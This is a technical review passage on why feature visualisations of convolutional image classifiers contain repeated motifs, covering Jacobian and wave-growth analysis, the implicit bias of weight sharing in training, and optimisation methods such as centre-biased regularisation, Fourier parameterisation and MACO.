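In a network made only of convolutions and ReLUs, the Jacobian is a product $D_n M_n \cdots D_1 M_1$. Each $M_l$ is the matrix of a convolution. Each $D_l$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every ReLU that is on and a 0 for every ReLU that is off. For a given photograph, the ReLUs are on in some places and off in others, so the product is not a convolution. But over many photographs, a ReLU in the top left corner may be on about as often as one in the middle. If all the ReLUs in the first layer are on with the same probability $c$, the average of $J^{\mathsf T}J$ for that layer is $c\,M_1^{\mathsf T}M_1$. This is a convolution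 followed by the same convolution with its filter flipped, and together they make a single convolution. (Borders cause a small error, which Tursynbek and colleagues estimate from the ratio of the filter's width to the image's, under 5% here.)

For deeper layers, the average of $J^{\mathsf T}J$ is still a convolution if we also assume that the on and off states of different layers are independent, and that the covariance between two states in the same layer depends only on the displacement between them. The convolution involves more filters at greater depth.

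Tursynbek and colleagues checked some of this in VGG-19. In each of the first six ReLU layers, a ReLU's probability of being on varied by between 8% and 17% of its mean, so a single value for each layer is a fair approximation. To test independence, they counted how often corresponding ReLUs in two layers were in the same state. For the three pairs of layers whose separate probabilities they also report, independence would give matches 48%, 53% and 55% of the time, and they found 48%, 52% and 55%. These figures are close, but the test is weak because it compares the layers position by position. A neuron that detects eyes must depend on earlier neurons that detect edges, and this comparison could easily miss that dependence.

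The theory also predicts that the pattern should become coarser with depth, since deeper layers involve more convolutions. In patterns computed for each of the first 15 layers of VGG-19, the typical size of the features did grow. However, VGG-19 halves its resolution at least three times within those layers, and each halving doubles the distance in the image between neighbouring neurons. The theory leaves out pooling, which could also make the patterns coarser, so the growth is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems.

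More important for feature visualisation, they found that the pattern hardly changed when they used a different batch of photographs, or even plain white images. The repetition evidently doesn't come from repeated objects in the photographs. The theory also needs the fewest assumptions for white images. If the input is uniform and the borders wrap around, all the ReLUs of a channel are in the same state, so with stride 1 and no pooling $J^{\mathsf T}J$ is exactly a convolution, even without averaging. But the network was trained, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the learned weights.

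Many of the patterns were close to single waves. Tursynbek and colleagues generated some patterns directly with an automaton, kept only their strongest Fourier modes, and found that most looked much the same. Some of the patterns made for InceptionV3 changed visibly, so a few waves cannot reproduce every pattern.

### Waves growing from a nearly uniform image

The same reasoning applies to gradient ascent on an image, at least at the start. What follows is a derivation, not an experimental finding. Let $a$ be a smooth, exactly shift-invariant objective, and let the starting image be a flat image $c$ plus faint noise $\varepsilon$. To a first approximation, the gradient is

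$$\nabla a(c + \varepsilon) \approx \nabla a(c) + H\varepsilon,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $a$ at $c$. The first term is flat and can only change the overall colour. Because both the objective and the flat image are unchanged by shifts, $H$ is circulant, so it multiplies each wave in the noise by a number $\lambda_k$. With step size $\eta$, the strength of that wave after $t$ steps is

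$$(1 + \eta\lambda_k)^t$$

times what it was, as long as $\varepsilon$ stays small and the flat part changes little. The wave with the largest $\lambda_k$ grows fastest and sets the spacing, while the random noise determines where its crests fall. Turing treated his chemicals in the same way. On a ring of cells, small irregularities are a sum of waves, and the fastest-growing wave determines the number of crests.

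For the filter 1, −1 with no ReLU and the layer objective, $\lambda_k$ is twice the squared gain. With a step size of 0.1, ten steps multiply the wave with four crests by 357, the one with three by 182, the one with two by 29, and the one with one by 3. The four-crest wave has then grown only about twice as much as the three-crest wave, and that ratio takes about fifty steps to reach 29. A larger image has many more waves with nearly the same growth rate, so the pattern would remain a patchwork of stripes of similar width for a long time.

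Standard ReLU networks don't satisfy the smoothness condition. They are piecewise linear, so the second derivatives of a channel's activation with respect to the pixels are zero almost everywhere. With the channel objective, $H$ is then also zero, and no wave grows faster than another. The derivation needs either smooth activation functions or an objective that squares the activations. The layer objective squares them, which gives $H = 2J^{\mathsf T}J$. Up to a factor, this is the same matrix as in the update that Tursynbek and colleagues analyse. Their update replaces the pattern with the sign of $J^{\mathsf T}J\varepsilon$, while gradient ascent adds a multiple of $J^{\mathsf T}J\varepsilon$ to the pattern, but both favour the same waves.

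One important exception to "almost everywhere" is a flat image passed through a filter that has no bias and whose weights add up to zero. Every ReLU then sits exactly at its threshold, where the derivative jumps. On the ring with the filter 1, −1, the channel objective then raises every pixel that is brighter than both its neighbours and lowers every pixel that is darker than both, all at the same speed. Using the same filters at every position therefore makes many copies grow at once, but the starting noise sets the distances between them, so there is no preferred spacing.

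In any network, the approximation stops holding once the pattern is strong enough to switch ReLUs on and off. The Jacobian then differs from place to place, and $J^{\mathsf T}J$ is no longer a convolution. Feature visualisation can take thousands of steps, so wave growth may well describe only a small part of a run.

### Stripes, textures and heads

The theory is most convincing for a network's earlier layers, where the images look like stripes or simple textures. In *Sensory Optimization* (2019), the examples from an earlier layer of GoogLeNet include curved diagonal lines, webbing, spots and grid squares. A few waves in different directions can add up to patterns much like these. The examples from a middle layer include pointed dog snouts, the tops of screws and bunches of fruit, which are much harder to explain with waves.

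A row of identical, evenly spaced heads is also a sum of waves. One wave has a single crest for each head, and the others have two, three or more. The eyes and the outline appear only if the crests line up correctly, but a linear layer with stride 1 amplifies each wave separately and gives no extra response when they do. Replacing the row with a plain wave of the same norm, at whichever of these frequencies the layer amplifies most, never lowers the layer objective. So in this theory, a row of heads can't score higher than the best plain wave. For heads to score higher, the network needs ReLUs and biases that respond to particular combinations of features, which the linear theory leaves out.

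Waves might still influence where the heads go. Later layers could turn stripes that form early in the optimisation into regularly spaced heads. If so, runs started from different noise should produce heads about the same distance apart but in different places, and this spacing should already be visible in the Fourier spectrum of the early steps. Mahendran and Vedaldi's irregularly spaced animals are hard to reconcile with a single dominant wave.

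## How weight sharing affects what a network learns

Weight sharing can affect a feature visualisation in two ways. It affects which weights the network learns during training, and it affects the later search for an image, because every position responds to a motif in the same way. The analysis of circulant matrices covers only the search, because it takes the filters as given. If training with shared weights tends to produce class scores that are highest for repeating patterns, the architecture contributes to the repetition even in networks whose scores are not shift-invariant.

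### Linear networks trained by gradient descent

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, compared two linear networks that learn to separate two classes. One is fully connected. The other has $L-1$ convolutional layers, with wrap-around borders and filters as wide as the image, followed by a fully connected layer with a single output. Because neither network has ReLUs, each reduces to a list of weights $\beta$, one per pixel. Its output for an image $x$ is $\langle\beta,x\rangle$, which multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds the results. Both networks can represent every possible $\beta$, so they differ only in how their layers combine to produce it.

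The theorem applies to separable data, meaning that at least one $\beta$ classifies every training image correctly. Usually many do. Gradient descent can then always reduce the loss further by scaling $\beta$ up, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction settles. For the fully connected network, at any depth, it settles on the solution of

$$\min_\beta \|\beta\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_n\langle\beta,x_n\rangle \ge 1 \text{ for every training image } x_n,$$

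where $y_n$ is $1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. For the convolutional network, the constraints are the same but the penalty is

$$\|\hat\beta\|_{2/L} = \Big(\sum_k |\hat\beta_k|^{2/L}\Big)^{L/2},$$

where $|\hat\beta_k|$ is the magnitude of the $k$-th Fourier mode of $\beta$. With one convolutional layer ($L=2$), training reaches the minimum. For deeper networks, Gunasekar and colleagues prove only that it reaches a stationary point, where no small permitted change lowers the penalty to first order. They also assume that the loss goes to zero and that the directions of the weights and gradients settle.

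Gradient descent tends to find solutions in which the sum of squared weights over all layers is small. A stack of convolutions multiplies Fourier coefficients, so each coefficient $\hat\beta_k$ of the network's overall linear filter $\beta$ is a product of $L$ numbers, one from each layer. The sum of their squares is smallest when all $L$ numbers have the same magnitude, and it then equals $L|\hat\beta_k|^{2/L}$. Summed over all frequencies, this penalty is lower for one strong wave than for many weak ones with the same total squared norm, and the difference grows with depth. In the fully connected network, the penalty depends only on the norm of $\beta$.

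On the ring of eight pixels, the penalties for two sets of weights of norm 1 are:

| Weights | Fully connected, any depth | Convolutional, 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair: 0.71 −0.71 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 | 2.51 | 6.52 | 17.1 |
| Alternating: 0.35 −0.35 0.35 −0.35 … | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If both sets of weights classified the training images equally well, training would favour neither set in the fully connected network, but would favour the alternating weights in the convolutional one.

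This matters for feature visualisation because the best image for a linear classifier is a copy of its weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\langle\beta,x\rangle \le \|\beta\|\,\|x\|,$$

with equality only when $x$ is a positive multiple of $\beta$. Visualising the convolutional network would therefore tend to give a few waves running across the whole image. The objective and the image optimiser are the same for both networks, so any difference between their images must come from training.

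The penalty also favours regular copies of a more complicated motif. If a motif appears four times in a row of pixels at equal spacing, only every fourth frequency is present. Compared with a single copy of the same total norm, this roughly halves the penalty for $L=2$. The theorem therefore gives a reason for repetition that the symmetry argument lacked, and it doesn't require a shift-invariant score. The final layer is fully connected, so the score can depend on position. (It has to. Lawrence, Georgiev and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Networks*, point out that an exactly invariant linear network can only output a multiple of the average pixel.)

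Lawrence and colleagues extend the theorem to all finite groups of symmetries, including rotations and reflections. They also connect it to an uncertainty principle, which for a row of $N$ pixels is

$$(\text{non-zero pixels}) \times (\text{non-zero Fourier coefficients}) \ge N.$$

A row of 224 pixels with only eight non-zero Fourier coefficients must have at least 28 non-zero pixels. A row with one bright pixel every eight pixels reaches this minimum. Weights with few Fourier modes therefore have to spread over the image, although they need not form recognisable copies of a motif.

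### Narrow filters

The theorem doesn't cover most convolutional networks, because their filters are only a few pixels wide. Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, calculated the corresponding penalty for two-layer linear networks with narrower filters. If the filter is one pixel wide, the penalty is proportional to the ordinary norm, as in a fully connected network. A layer with this filter still uses the same weight at every position, so weight sharing alone does not produce the preference for few waves.

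For filters two pixels wide and one input channel, the penalty is

$$2\sqrt{N}\,\sqrt{\inf_{-1<\alpha<1}\;\sum_k \frac{|\hat\beta_k|^2}{1+\alpha\cos(2\pi k/N)}}\,.$$

Low frequencies are penalised less when $\alpha$ is close to 1, and high frequencies are penalised less when it is close to −1. On the ring of eight, the penalty for the single pair is about 1.3 times that for the alternating weights, compared with 2.5 times for full-width filters. The preference remains but is much weaker, and it can favour either low or high frequencies. According to Jagadeesan and colleagues, *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) showed that for a single training image the solution keeps mostly low or mostly high frequencies, depending on the image.

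The theorem describes the limit of infinite training, so it leaves open how soon the preference appears. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, trained a two-layer linear convolutional network on artificial separable data and found that it approached the predicted solution slowly. An ordinary training run might stop long before reaching it.

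Lawrence and colleagues tested networks with ReLUs, which the theorem also doesn't cover. They approximated each network by a linear function near each training example and found that these functions again had the predicted kind of sparse spectrum. However, one of these tests used only ten random data points, and its symmetries included rotations and reflections, so it was very different from a test on a photograph classifier.

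### Four architectures on CIFAR-10

Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) came closest to directly testing what weight sharing does in training, in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*. They trained fully connected, full-width convolutional, ordinary convolutional and locally connected networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel-wide photographs in ten classes. Each network had one or three hidden layers, with or without ReLUs. They compared the Fourier spectra of the weights and of adversarial perturbations. For networks with ReLUs, they used the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels instead of the weights.

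The ordinary convolutional networks and the locally connected networks had filters of the same size, so they differed in weight sharing but not in locality. Comparing them therefore isolates the effect of weight sharing, which Tsuzuku and Sato's comparison of convolutional networks with perceptrons could not do.

The linear networks with full-width filters behaved as the theorem predicts. The average sum of the weights' Fourier magnitudes, divided by the weights' average norm, roughly measures how many Fourier modes the weights use. Lower values mean fewer modes.

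| Linear network | One hidden layer | Three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Full-width convolutional | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Ordinary convolutional | 5.2 | 4.8 |

The ordinary convolutional networks spread their weights over more modes than the fully connected ones. Regularly spaced copies would concentrate the weights in fewer modes, so this is evidence that the theorem's prediction of repetition does not extend to ordinary convolutional networks.

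The ordinary networks had a bias toward high frequencies, which grew stronger with depth. The locally connected networks had much less of this bias, especially with three hidden layers. Ortega Caro and colleagues conclude that small filters are not enough to produce the bias and that weight sharing is also needed.

They also tested this by hiding a clue to the class in the images. For each class, they generated a random pattern within a narrow band of frequencies and added it to the spectrum of every training and test image of that class. A network that noticed the pattern could classify the images without recognising what they showed. The high-frequency pattern was a thousand times weaker than the low-frequency one, to allow for the much weaker high frequencies in photographs. These are the accuracies of the linear networks with three hidden layers:

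| Network | Low-frequency clue | Medium-frequency clue | High-frequency clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |
| Full-width convolutional | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Locally connected | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Ordinary convolutional | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |

With no added clue, most of the linear networks reached about 41%, but the full-width network with three hidden layers reached 36% and the locally connected network with one hidden layer reached 35%. The locally connected network therefore made some use of the high-frequency clue, but the ordinary convolutional network used it almost perfectly. With one hidden layer, the gap was much smaller (46.2% against 53.6%). The full-width network also shares its weights but gained only about five percentage points from the high-frequency clue, so the large advantage requires both small filters and weight sharing.

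All of these linear networks end in a fully connected layer and can in principle represent the same classifiers, so the large gap between the last two rows must come from training. A preference for high frequencies would produce this gap, but so would slower learning in the locally connected network, which has to find the clue separately at each position. The networks trained for at least 40 passes through the data, but a locally connected network might need many more.

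### The uncertainty principle and high frequencies

Ortega Caro and colleagues explain the preference for high frequencies with another form of the uncertainty principle. A filter confined to a few pixels can't also be confined to a few frequencies, so it can't respond to low frequencies alone. They argue that the share of high frequencies increases in a stack of convolutional layers, where the layers' Fourier coefficients multiply.

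In linear networks trained on greyscale photographs, with filters from 3 to 32 pixels wide, narrower filters had a larger share of their squared weights at high frequencies. The difference increased with depth.

But the uncertainty principle only limits how purely low-frequency a small filter can be, and doesn't make the filter favour high frequencies. The filter 1, 1 is as small as the filter 1, −1 and responds most to a flat image. On the ring of eight, 68% of its squared gain is at waves with at most one crest. Applying it twice gives the filter 1, 2, 1, whose share is 82%. This contradicts their proof for stacks, which would cap the share at 46%, the product of the shares for the single layers. Stacking small filters can strengthen either end of the spectrum, so training must determine which.

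Ortega Caro and colleagues found that all the architectures produced adversarial perturbations with similar spectra on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which they attribute to the lack of useful high-frequency information in the digits. The differences between architectures reappeared on CIFAR-100, which has photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10 but more classes. Small shared filters seem to make fine detail easier to learn mainly when it helps to tell the classes apart.

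### Vision transformers

Ortega Caro and colleagues also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, using patches 2, 4 or 8 pixels wide. For comparison, they trained a ResNet-18, a convolutional classifier, and stopped when it reached a similar accuracy of about 80%. The perturbations that fooled the transformers contained more low frequencies than those that fooled the ResNet. Smaller patches led to higher-frequency perturbations, consistent with the result for small filters.

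A vision transformer first converts each image patch into a list of numbers, using the same weights for every patch, which is a convolution whose stride equals the filter width. When Ortega Caro and colleagues gave each patch its own weights instead, the perturbations shifted to still lower frequencies at all three patch sizes. With patches 2 and 8 pixels wide, the modified versions were about four percentage points less accurate than the originals, which could have affected the spectrum, but with 4-pixel patches the accuracies were almost equal (80.2% and 80.1%).

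This second comparison also changes mainly the weight sharing, and its result agrees with the first. The change removed only part of the sharing, though, because the later layers of a transformer also apply the same weights to every patch.

Neither comparison seems to have a published replication. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) gives independent support for the broader difference between the two kinds of network. It reports that the medium and high frequencies of adversarial examples cause the errors in convolutional networks, while the low and medium frequencies cause them in transformers. These networks differ in much more than weight sharing, so the result can't confirm that weight sharing is the cause.

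### High frequency is not repetition

None of these experiments produced feature visualisations. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a particular photograph, while a feature visualisation can differ from its starting image as much as the regulariser allows. In the linear networks, where theory predicts that the weights and the perturbations should be proportional, the rank correlation between their spectra was only 0.24 to 0.35. Ortega Caro and colleagues suggest that an attack may need only some of the directions to which the network is sensitive. An image 32 pixels wide also has little room for several copies of a recognisable object.

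A more basic problem is that an image can contain high frequencies without repeating, and can repeat without containing many high frequencies. On the ring of eight, one adjacent pair of light and dark pixels has 68% of its squared norm in waves with three or four crests, the highest frequencies available, although the pair appears only once. The cellular automaton's final row of twelve cells, + + + − − − + + + − − −, repeats exactly, but most of its squared norm is in the low-frequency wave with two crests.

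The lighthouses and ostrich heads in published feature visualisations are many pixels wide, so the distances between them correspond to low frequencies. A preference for high frequencies might help explain fine texture in these images, or the static that appears without a regulariser, but it doesn't explain why an image contains five lighthouses.

Regularly spaced copies of a motif would appear as separate peaks in the spectra that Ortega Caro and colleagues report, but a general shift towards high frequencies could come from sharper edges in a single object.

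### Faster learning or different learning

More recent theory bears on whether weight sharing changes what a network learns or only how fast it learns. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) analyses convolutional and locally connected networks with equal receptive fields. Both learned to reproduce the output of a fixed convolutional "teacher" network from random inputs with $P$ positions and many features at each.

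When the inputs at different positions were uncorrelated, both networks went through the same sequence of errors, but the convolutional one did so exactly $P$ times faster. At each step, every position contributes to the gradient of its shared filter, while each filter in the locally connected network gets a contribution only from its own position. If this result applied to CIFAR-10, with its 1,024 positions, the locally connected network could need about a thousand times as many steps, which would be more than enough to explain its poor use of the high-frequency clue.

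The exact factor doesn't carry over to photographs, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. Mori and Weber found that when positions were correlated, the locally connected network had a lower error than the convolutional network at the same learning rate. When they chose the best learning rate for each network, the locally connected network did better in short training runs and the convolutional network did better in long ones. Even so, the analysis shows that a large difference in accuracy after a fixed amount of training doesn't necessarily mean the networks would eventually learn different things.

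*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) found a similar delay in deeper networks trained on artificial languages with several levels of structure. The locally connected network learned the lowest level as quickly as the convolutional one, but needed noticeably more training steps for the next improvement, and more still for the one after that. If image classifiers behave the same way, weight sharing would matter less for edges and textures than for the objects built from them.

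These results are compatible with the theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues, in which the architectures end up with different weights however long they train, because the two problems differ in how many sets of weights fit the data. Mori and Weber's networks receive a new example at every step, and only weights that match the teacher reduce the error to zero. In the theorem, many sets of weights classify the training images perfectly, and the architecture affects which of them gradient descent selects. Photograph classifiers usually have far more freedom in their weights than Mori and Weber's networks, so weight sharing could affect what they learn as well as how fast.

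Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, found both effects in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In a linear model of $N$ pixels with full-width filters, weight sharing makes every Fourier mode converge $N$ times faster without changing their order: the modes that vary most across the training images still come first. But it also changes the final result. The model learns the same distribution as if its training set contained every image shifted to every possible position, so it loses any information about where things usually are. (Being linear, it retains only averages and correlations, not whole objects.)

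The order of learning could also change in practical networks. A convolutional network trained on photographs of faces first generated locally coherent patches, while a fully connected network first generated the rough outline of a face. The convolutional network learned many modes almost at once. Wang and Pehlevan think small filters are the likely reason in theory, since each filter affects many frequencies together. In their experiments, however, the number of channels appeared to be the main factor, and networks with few channels learned more slowly and kept more of the predicted order. Patches that are coherent only locally resemble the scattered parts in feature visualisations, but these patches appeared early in the training of a generator, and the fully trained network could behave differently.

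A network can also learn similar detectors in several places without built-in weight sharing. Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, trained a fully connected network on almost 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. They repeatedly removed the 30% of its remaining weights that were closest to zero and retrained it. With 99% of the weights gone, its accuracy had risen from under 9% to over 12%. Many of the surviving first-layer neurons responded to edges or patches of colour in small regions, and very similar detectors appeared at different positions, even though they had not added shifted copies of the photographs to the training data. When they used much less data, the local structure disappeared.

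The photographs evidently contain enough similar detail in different places for a network to learn part of what weight sharing imposes. If later layers learned to add up the outputs of such detectors, copies of a motif could raise a class score in a fully connected network too. The effect would vary across the image, because the pruned network kept more connections near the centre and edges, where Pellegrini and Biroli say the training photographs have more structure.

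## How the optimisation procedure produces and removes copies

The number of copies in an image depends on the optimisation procedure as well as on the weights and the objective. Gradient ascent on the same network can produce one milk can or several, depending on where it starts and which pixels it can change. Researchers have altered the procedure in many ways, often to remove copies. Their evidence comes directly from feature visualisations rather than from adversarial perturbations, but they judged nearly all of it by eye.

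### How copies start

Nguyen and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that a step of gradient ascent often both strengthens the ostriches already in an image and starts fragments of new ones. The gradient contains one number for each pixel and colour, with no indication of whether a change belongs to an old ostrich or a new one. Strengthening the old ostriches without starting new ones therefore requires a further rule about where ostriches may appear.

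A strong copy need not stop a faint one from growing. On the ring of eight pixels, with the filter 1, −1, ReLU and no bias, suppose the image is 1 −1 0 0 0.1 −0.1 0 0. The slope of ReLU is the same for every positive input, so the channel objective increases the amplitude of both pairs at the same rate. After ten steps of size 0.1, the image is 2 −2 0 0 1.1 −1.1 0 0, and the faint pair has risen from a tenth of the strong pair's amplitude to more than half. The layer objective multiplies both pairs by the same factor, so their ratio stays at ten to one. A threshold can prevent the faint pair from growing. With a bias of −1, the faint pair produces no activation and so gets no gradient.

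Random noise contains many faint copies. In white noise, a pixel is brighter than both its neighbours a third of the time, and with this filter the channel objective raises every such pixel, so a row of 224 pixels would start with about 75 copies. A detector of ostrich heads needs far more than one bright pixel, so noise contains fewer starting points for it. But wherever the noise pushes a neuron in its channel above the threshold, the optimisation will start to form a head at that neuron's position. Copies can also form without initial noise, since the ostrich heads of Simonyan and colleagues grew from an image of zeros.

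### Centre-biased optimisation

Nguyen and colleagues noticed in preliminary experiments that very strong smoothing, by blurring or by a heavy total variation penalty, gave a blurry image of a single centred object. They based centre-biased regularisation on this, a procedure that starts with a blurry object and then sharpens it while updating the middle of the image more than the edges.

Each iteration takes a step of gradient ascent and then replaces the image with a smoother one nearby. A weight controls how close the smoother image must stay to the original, so a low weight allows heavy blurring. The procedure has five phases, and the first three do most of the work:

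| Phase | Canvas width in pixels | Iterations | Step size | Weight on staying close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 227 | 150 | 11 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 272 | 150 | 6 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 327 | 150 | 1 | 2 |

In phase 1, the canvas is the same size as the network's input, so the optimiser can change the whole image, but the smoothing leaves only a blurry shape. Nguyen and colleagues then enlarge the image by 20% at the start of phase 2 and again at the start of phase 3. The network still takes only a 227 × 227 pixel patch at a time, and the centre of each patch must lie in a small square in the middle of the canvas. By phase 3, a centred patch leaves a border of 50 pixels untouched on every side. The step size falls from phase to phase so that the optimiser keeps the object it found first and is less likely to start new fragments late in the run.

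The last two phases only sharpen the image, using just the central 127 × 127 pixels of each gradient. Phase 4 runs 30 iterations on the middle of the image, and phase 5 runs ten on patches from anywhere in the image to even out the sharpness.

The resulting images had far fewer duplicated fragments, but Nguyen and colleagues say the method doesn't guarantee a single object. They give no counts. They also didn't test the parts of the method separately, so the improvement could come from the smoothing, the growing canvas, the shrinking steps or the restriction to the centre.

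Their preliminary experiments suggest that smoothing alone removes many of the copies. One reason may be that the total variation penalty increases with the length of an object's outline. A flat square 100 pixels wide has the same area as four squares 50 pixels wide, but the four have twice the total outline, and so twice the total variation at the same contrast. For copies of a fixed size, the penalty on each doesn't depend on how many there are, but the penalty favours larger objects, and fewer of those fit in the image. Smoothing treats all positions alike, so it doesn't explain why the single object was in the middle. AlexNet's padding or its fully connected layers could be responsible.

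### Why jitter leaves the copies in place

Nguyen and colleagues describe a version of jitter in which each step optimises a random 227 × 227 pixel patch of a canvas 272 pixels wide. The resulting images were crisp but still contained repeated fragments. They thought images made with total variation alone looked as good as images made with both total variation and jitter.

A shift moves all the copies together, so the distances between them stay the same. The number of copies in the input also stays the same, except for any that move past the edge.

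Jitter on a larger canvas even favours the centre slightly. The patch can take 46 positions in each direction, or 2,116 in all. The middle 182 × 182 pixels of the canvas fall inside the patch at every position, while a corner pixel falls inside it at only one. The copies persisted anyway, so a mild preference for the centre evidently isn't enough to remove them.

### Starting from photographs

Starting from an average of 15 similar photographs, as in the grocery store images, also reduced repetition without eliminating it. Nguyen and colleagues tried averages of 1, 50, 100 and 200 photographs too, and 15 worked best.

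The average image that the optimiser starts from may shape the result in one of two ways. It may supply a rough layout of colours, which the optimiser fills in, or it may act as a stack of translucent photographs, from which the optimiser recovers one or several. To test this, researchers blended two photographs of the same class in different proportions and optimised each blend. The result usually showed the type of scene in one photograph or the other, and seldom a mixture, but it kept only the general style and not details such as the number of ostriches.

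For hidden neurons in the fully connected layers, the starting image mattered much less. One neuron's images kept converging to something like a turtle wearing goggles, even when optimisation started from an average of human faces or of cars. A good starting image can steer the optimiser, but for some neurons most starting images seem to lead to the same result.

Adding centre-biased optimisation to the averaged starts made no substantial difference to the images. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the averages already provided the layout, since most ImageNet photographs show one object in the middle. If so, both remedies work partly by steering the object towards the centre of the image.

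### Centring and zoom

Ghiasi and colleagues restrict the search in simpler ways. In centring, the optimiser first works on a small patch in the middle of the image. It then adds a border of random noise, optimises the larger patch, and repeats these steps until the image reaches full size. In zoom, the optimiser starts with the whole image at low resolution and enlarges it after each round of optimisation.

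With centring, the Border Terrier's features no longer scatter to the edges, and the image grows outwards from a detailed patch around the dog's eye. Without zoom, the image of a jay splits the bird at the edges. With zoom, the early rounds produce a sensible overall structure, and later rounds add texture. These comparisons mostly concern the position and size of the content, so they are only indirect evidence about the number of copies.

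The full method, Plug-In Inversion, combines the two steps. For an image 224 pixels wide, it starts with 28 × 28 pixels of noise. The first stage enlarges this to 42 pixels and adds a noise border to make 56. The second enlarges it to 70 and adds a border to make 84, and so on until the seventh stage, where the border takes the image from 210 pixels to 224. Each stage runs for 400 steps. Each new border is only 7 pixels wide, which leaves room for more background but hardly for another dog's head, so a second dog would have to replace something the optimiser had already produced.

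Ghiasi and colleagues also had other networks classify their images. For images made from a vision transformer, the average accuracy was 77.0%, compared with 35.2% for images made with a DeepDream-style procedure. These accuracies don't measure repetition, since a picture crowded with terriers is still easy to recognise, and extra copies can raise a classifier's confidence, as they did in the evolved images. The two procedures also differ in more than centring and zoom, because Plug-In Inversion randomly changes the colours at each step and averages over several recoloured versions.

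### Fourier parameterisation

Instead of changing pixels directly, one can change the strengths and phases of the Fourier modes that make up the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert recommend this in *Feature Visualization*, with the modes scaled to give the low frequencies a head start. If $z_k$ is the number that the optimiser adjusts for mode $k$ and $w_k$ is a fixed scale, the image contains that mode with coefficient $\hat x_k = w_k z_k$. A step of plain gradient ascent on $z_k$ then changes the image by

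$$\Delta \hat x_k = \eta\, w_k^2\, \hat g_k,$$

where $\hat g_k$ is the same mode's coefficient in the ordinary gradient. With $w_k = 1/k$ and equal gradients, a wave with one crest changes a hundred times as fast as a wave with ten. (In practice, most people use the optimiser Adam, which rescales the steps, so the factor is different.) Broad shapes therefore form before fine detail. This kind of rescaling is called preconditioning.

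Preconditioning does not move the maxima of the objective, but if there are many, it can change which one the optimiser reaches from a given starting image. The same starting noise could therefore produce a different number of copies with preconditioning than without it.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert weren't sure whether preconditioning changes the result of the search or only speeds it up. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so it may reach the same result more slowly. But when they switched off all the other regularisers, preconditioning still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns. They also warn that a fair comparison is difficult because each version needs its own settings.

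Their doubt suggests that many published images come from optimisation runs that stopped before converging. If a run stopped while several heads were still growing, we can't tell from the final image whether one of them would eventually have replaced the others.

Zhu and Cangelosi used a Fourier parameterisation with random shifts, rotations and changes of scale, and ran the optimisation for 1,000 steps. These settings produced MobileNet's clusters of ladybirds and butterflies, so the method doesn't prevent copies. It might have reduced them, but Zhu and Cangelosi didn't publish matching images made in pixel space.

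### Fixed magnitudes and random crops

Fel, Boissin and colleagues introduced MACO in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) because the older Fourier method failed on newer networks. They found that the older method's images for a vision transformer had much more high-frequency content than photographs do. MACO prevents this by keeping the Fourier magnitudes fixed.

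The constraint doesn't favour any position, because shifting an image changes the phases of its modes but not their magnitudes. It also allows irregular copies, and Fel and colleagues acknowledge that visualisations often suffer from "repeated patterns or unimportant elements". They deal with this by averaging the gradients from the whole run and fading out the areas of the finished image where the average is small. This can hide a weak copy, but it doesn't stop the optimiser from producing one, and copies that received strong gradients stay visible.

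MACO's random crops could even encourage copies. At each step, MACO gives the network a random crop, on average a quarter of the image, enlarged to the full input size. The optimiser therefore raises the average score over many crops. Most crops would miss a single lighthouse in one corner, but nearly every crop would contain at least one if there were lighthouses all over the image. Ordinary jitter doesn't have this effect because it keeps almost the whole image in view. Fel and colleagues tested their method without the crops and found that the class score rose, but they didn't report the effect on copies.

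### Learned image priors

A learned prior is a model of what real images look like, usually an image generator. The optimiser adjusts the generator's input instead of the pixels, so the result is always an image that the generator can produce. A generator trained on photographs of single objects will seldom produce an image of five lighthouses.

Learned priors produce the most realistic-looking visualisations, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn that it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior. Fel and colleagues avoid learned priors for the same reason. A visualisation with one lighthouse shows that such an image can activate the neuron strongly, but not that the neuron responds less to five lighthouses, because the generator may never have produced an image with five during optimisation.

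### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Many researchers still use procedures that have no step aimed specifically at copies. *SALVE* (2025) starts from random noise, penalises pixel values and total variation, and applies random transformations. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses the 2017 procedure with a software library's default rotations, changes of scale and crops. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* uses MACO.

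*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) is an exception in treating repetition as a fault to remove. Its procedure makes the image's activations in several layers resemble those for real photographs, usually 50 from the class in question, instead of maximising the activation. For each channel, it sorts the activations from all positions by size, does the same for the photographs, and penalises the squared differences between the sorted lists.

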